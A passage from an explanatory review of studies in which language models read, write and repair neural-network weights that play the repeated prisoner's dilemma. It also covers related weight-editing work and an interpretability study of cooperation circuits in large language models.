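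| Defect first, then always cooperate if the opponent opened with C and always defect if it opened with D | 2.93 | 1.00 | 1.965 |

The strategy in the last row is the best possible. Opening with D lowers the score by 0.07 against tit-for-tat and raises it by 0.10 against always-defect, so it raises the average score unless tit-for-tat makes up more than about 59% of the pool. No familiar strategy plays this way, because the player has to ignore tit-for-tat's retaliation in round 2.

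Crayton reports each answer's shortfall as a fraction of the gap between the best strategy and the better of the two constant ones. In the example, tit-for-tat's shortfall is 0.015/0.465, or about 3%. No familiar strategy was optimal in 17 of the 20 problems. The model found an optimal strategy in all 20 when it could answer with a state machine, which a program then compiled into weights. It succeeded in 18 when it listed only the nonzero weights, and in 13 when it wrote out every weight. Its errors in the weight formats apparently came from writing the strategy as weights, not from choosing the wrong strategy. Crayton warns that 20 problems are too few to rank the formats. Still, the model did better with the state machine than with the full list in all seven problems where the two formats gave different results, and a result this one-sided would happen by chance only about once in 64 comparisons.

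An evolutionary search over the same weights, starting from all zeros, barely improved on a constant strategy. Its median shortfall was 83% with 10,000 exact evaluations and 82% with 1,000. An optimal set of weights existed in every case, so a failed search is poor evidence that a network can't express a strategy. Starting from zero made this search harder, though, because a change to a hidden unit's incoming weight has no effect until its outgoing weight changes too. The search was also short by the standards of evolutionary experiments. Each of McNally's runs evaluated 2.5 million networks.

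### Why a two-entry fault is hard to mend

For the repair task, Crayton took a network that played well and changed its move for one state. The model received the weights and a description of the opponents, and had to correct the network and give the shortest partner sequence that led to a wrong move. A repair was successful if it made the network optimal again. The model repaired the network in 4 of 18 replies and found the right sequence in 5, but did both in only 2. In the other 3 replies with the right sequence, it failed to fix the fault. Crayton writes that the model never repaired a network it had misdiagnosed, but according to these counts it made 2 repairs without a correct diagnosis.

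The change affected two entries. Each hidden unit has one weight to the output for C and another to the output for D, and the network plays the move with the larger output. Suppose a unit should add 5 to the output for C, and the fault has moved that 5 to the output for D. If nothing else affects the outputs, only removing the 5 from D leaves them tied at 0, and only restoring the 5 to C leaves them tied at 5. Making both changes repairs the network. A single large weight to C could also outweigh the faulty one, but choosing it requires knowing the faulty weight's value.

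In 14 of the 18 replies, the model changed one entry or none. The prompt said the network was "changed in one output", which may have encouraged this. When Crayton reworded the prompt to describe a wrong move in one state, only nine replies changed too few entries, and the median correction grew from one entry to two. However, the number of repairs fell from 4 of 18 to 2.

The fault is also hard to find because the altered weights correctly implement a different strategy, so nothing in the network looks damaged. To see that one move is wrong, the model must work out the best strategy for the pool, recover the strategy that the network plays, and compare them. It can trace the wrong move to particular weights only after it has done this.

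Crayton's evolutionary search did no better when it started from the faulty networks. It repaired none of the six with 1,000 evaluations and one of them with 10,000. The search has to find the right pair among the 741,153 possible pairs of the 1,218 entries, and then suitable values for both. Someone who knew the kind of fault and could score the network could find it in at most 32 evaluations by swapping each hidden unit's two output weights in turn.

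These results come from one language model and few problems. The 18 repair replies cover only six networks, and in three of them the model made the same inadequate correction all three times, so the replies are far from independent. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the repair rate would run from 9% to 45%. The study also does not show whether the model could read networks with a million weights as successfully. *WeightBench* (2026), a broader test of the same abilities, also reports that language models can write small working policies but are not precise enough to fix faults.

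### The larger networks of Takehi and colleagues

Crayton's tasks follow *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT posted on 2 November 2026, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of networks trained to play video games, and the model named all four games. It also wrote a 20,486-weight network for Breakout that scored 517, whereas a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

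Astra repaired a controller that had failed every time, and the controller then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. This result looks much better than Crayton's, but the two success rates don't show which model is better at repair. Astra received the controller's score and a recording of a failed episode, and it could change thousands of weights to restore the missing behaviour. Crayton's model had neither kind of feedback, and its networks still played reasonably well.

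Takehi and colleagues' best-known repair was to a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1% after Astra changed 0.016% of its weights. The news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) attributes the gain to Qwen repeating itself less. Before the change, 93% of its answers reached the length limit, mostly because of repetition, and afterwards 33% did. The edit taught Qwen no new mathematics, and the same approach brought no significant gain in a small model that rarely repeated itself.

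Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated several of these experiments. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the trained network's score of 25 reflects weak training, since other researchers have reached 679 with a tuned version of the same method, though perhaps under different scoring. When they shuffled the weights of the game networks, the models named the games no better than chance. This control matters because a network's shape can reveal the answer. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that the numbers of inputs and outputs may already suggest what data a network was trained on. Crayton's networks all have the same shape, so shape can't reveal their strategies.

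The Breakout network was a compiled program with only 815 nonzero weights. Some of its units track the ball's direction and others predict where the ball will land. Two language models translated the network into ordinary code without running it, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. Trained networks were harder to read. On three new games, Astra found where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. When asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task that no simple program can do, Astra produced attempts that averaged 50% correct, compared with 97% for a trained network.

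Strategies such as tit-for-two-tats are short programs, so repeated games are well suited to this kind of reading and writing of weights. But a network whose weights evolved under noise, with graded memories and units that are only partly useful, may be more like the digit recogniser.

### What carries over to large language models

Experimenters can test an explanation of a large language model's behavior by intervening on the model, even though it can't be reduced to a diagram of its hidden states because it has billions of weights and receives its history as text. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) took this approach to the prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. Each of four open models played 50 rounds against a copy of itself. When asked only for a move, the three larger models (32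 to 72 billion parameters) cooperated in every round, while the smallest, Llama-3-8B, cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

To see how Llama-3-8B reached its choice, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos converted its internal values after each of its 32 layers into a choice, as if the model had ended there. After histories of mutual defection, defection was the more likely choice through roughly the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 0.95 near the end, before the last layer lowered it to 0.39. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probability rose similarly late but ended at 0.82.

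These readings describe the computation but don't show what causes the choice, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also changed the model's internal values directly. They had previously found a weighted combination of these values, called a direction, that was related to cooperation. They fixed its value at one layer, only for the last word of the prompt. As they raised it from −30 to +30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0 to 0.925. This intervention changes hidden values rather than weights, like setting unit 2 to 1 in the tit-for-two-tats network.

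When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their search for the direction on three new sets of prompts, they got nearly the same direction each time, but it was unrelated to the original one. Fixing the value along the new direction barely affected the model's choice. The original direction does control cooperation in Llama-3-8B, but the method that produced it doesn't reliably find such directions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also intervened only in Llama-3-8B, which normally defects, and not in the models that always cooperated.

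They also claim that the size of the last layer's correction matches how three of the models play when they reason step by step, but their own figures contradict this. The 70-billion-parameter model had the most cooperative final reading, 0.82, but defected almost every time when it reasoned step by step. They describe its distance of 0.00 from equilibrium as full cooperation, although on their scale 0 means mutual defection and 2 means full cooperation.

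The evidence that wording matters is stronger. When the moves were renamed Circle and Square and the payoffs stayed the same, the three larger models cooperated in 36% to 52% of rounds instead of every round. In Llama-3-8B, the late rise towards cooperation disappeared. A small network that receives the moves as +1 and −1 has no associations with their names, so a strategy read from its weights can't depend on those names. Experimenters testing a language model for reciprocity need to repeat every test with neutral names.

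These results don't show where the models represent reciprocity. At every layer of Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier could tell from the internal values whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting. But the model was more likely to defect than cooperate after all 100 test histories, so a model can represent its partner's moves without changing its preferred move. The larger models did respond to their partners. They always cooperated with each other, but when one was paired with Llama-3-8B, both ended up defecting in almost every round. Turning up the cooperative direction may work like raising the bias of a single sigmoid unit, which makes cooperation more likely whatever the partner did. One could test whether it also affects reciprocity by fixing the direction's strength at several values and, at each, comparing the chance of cooperation after histories that differ only in the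 partner's moves.
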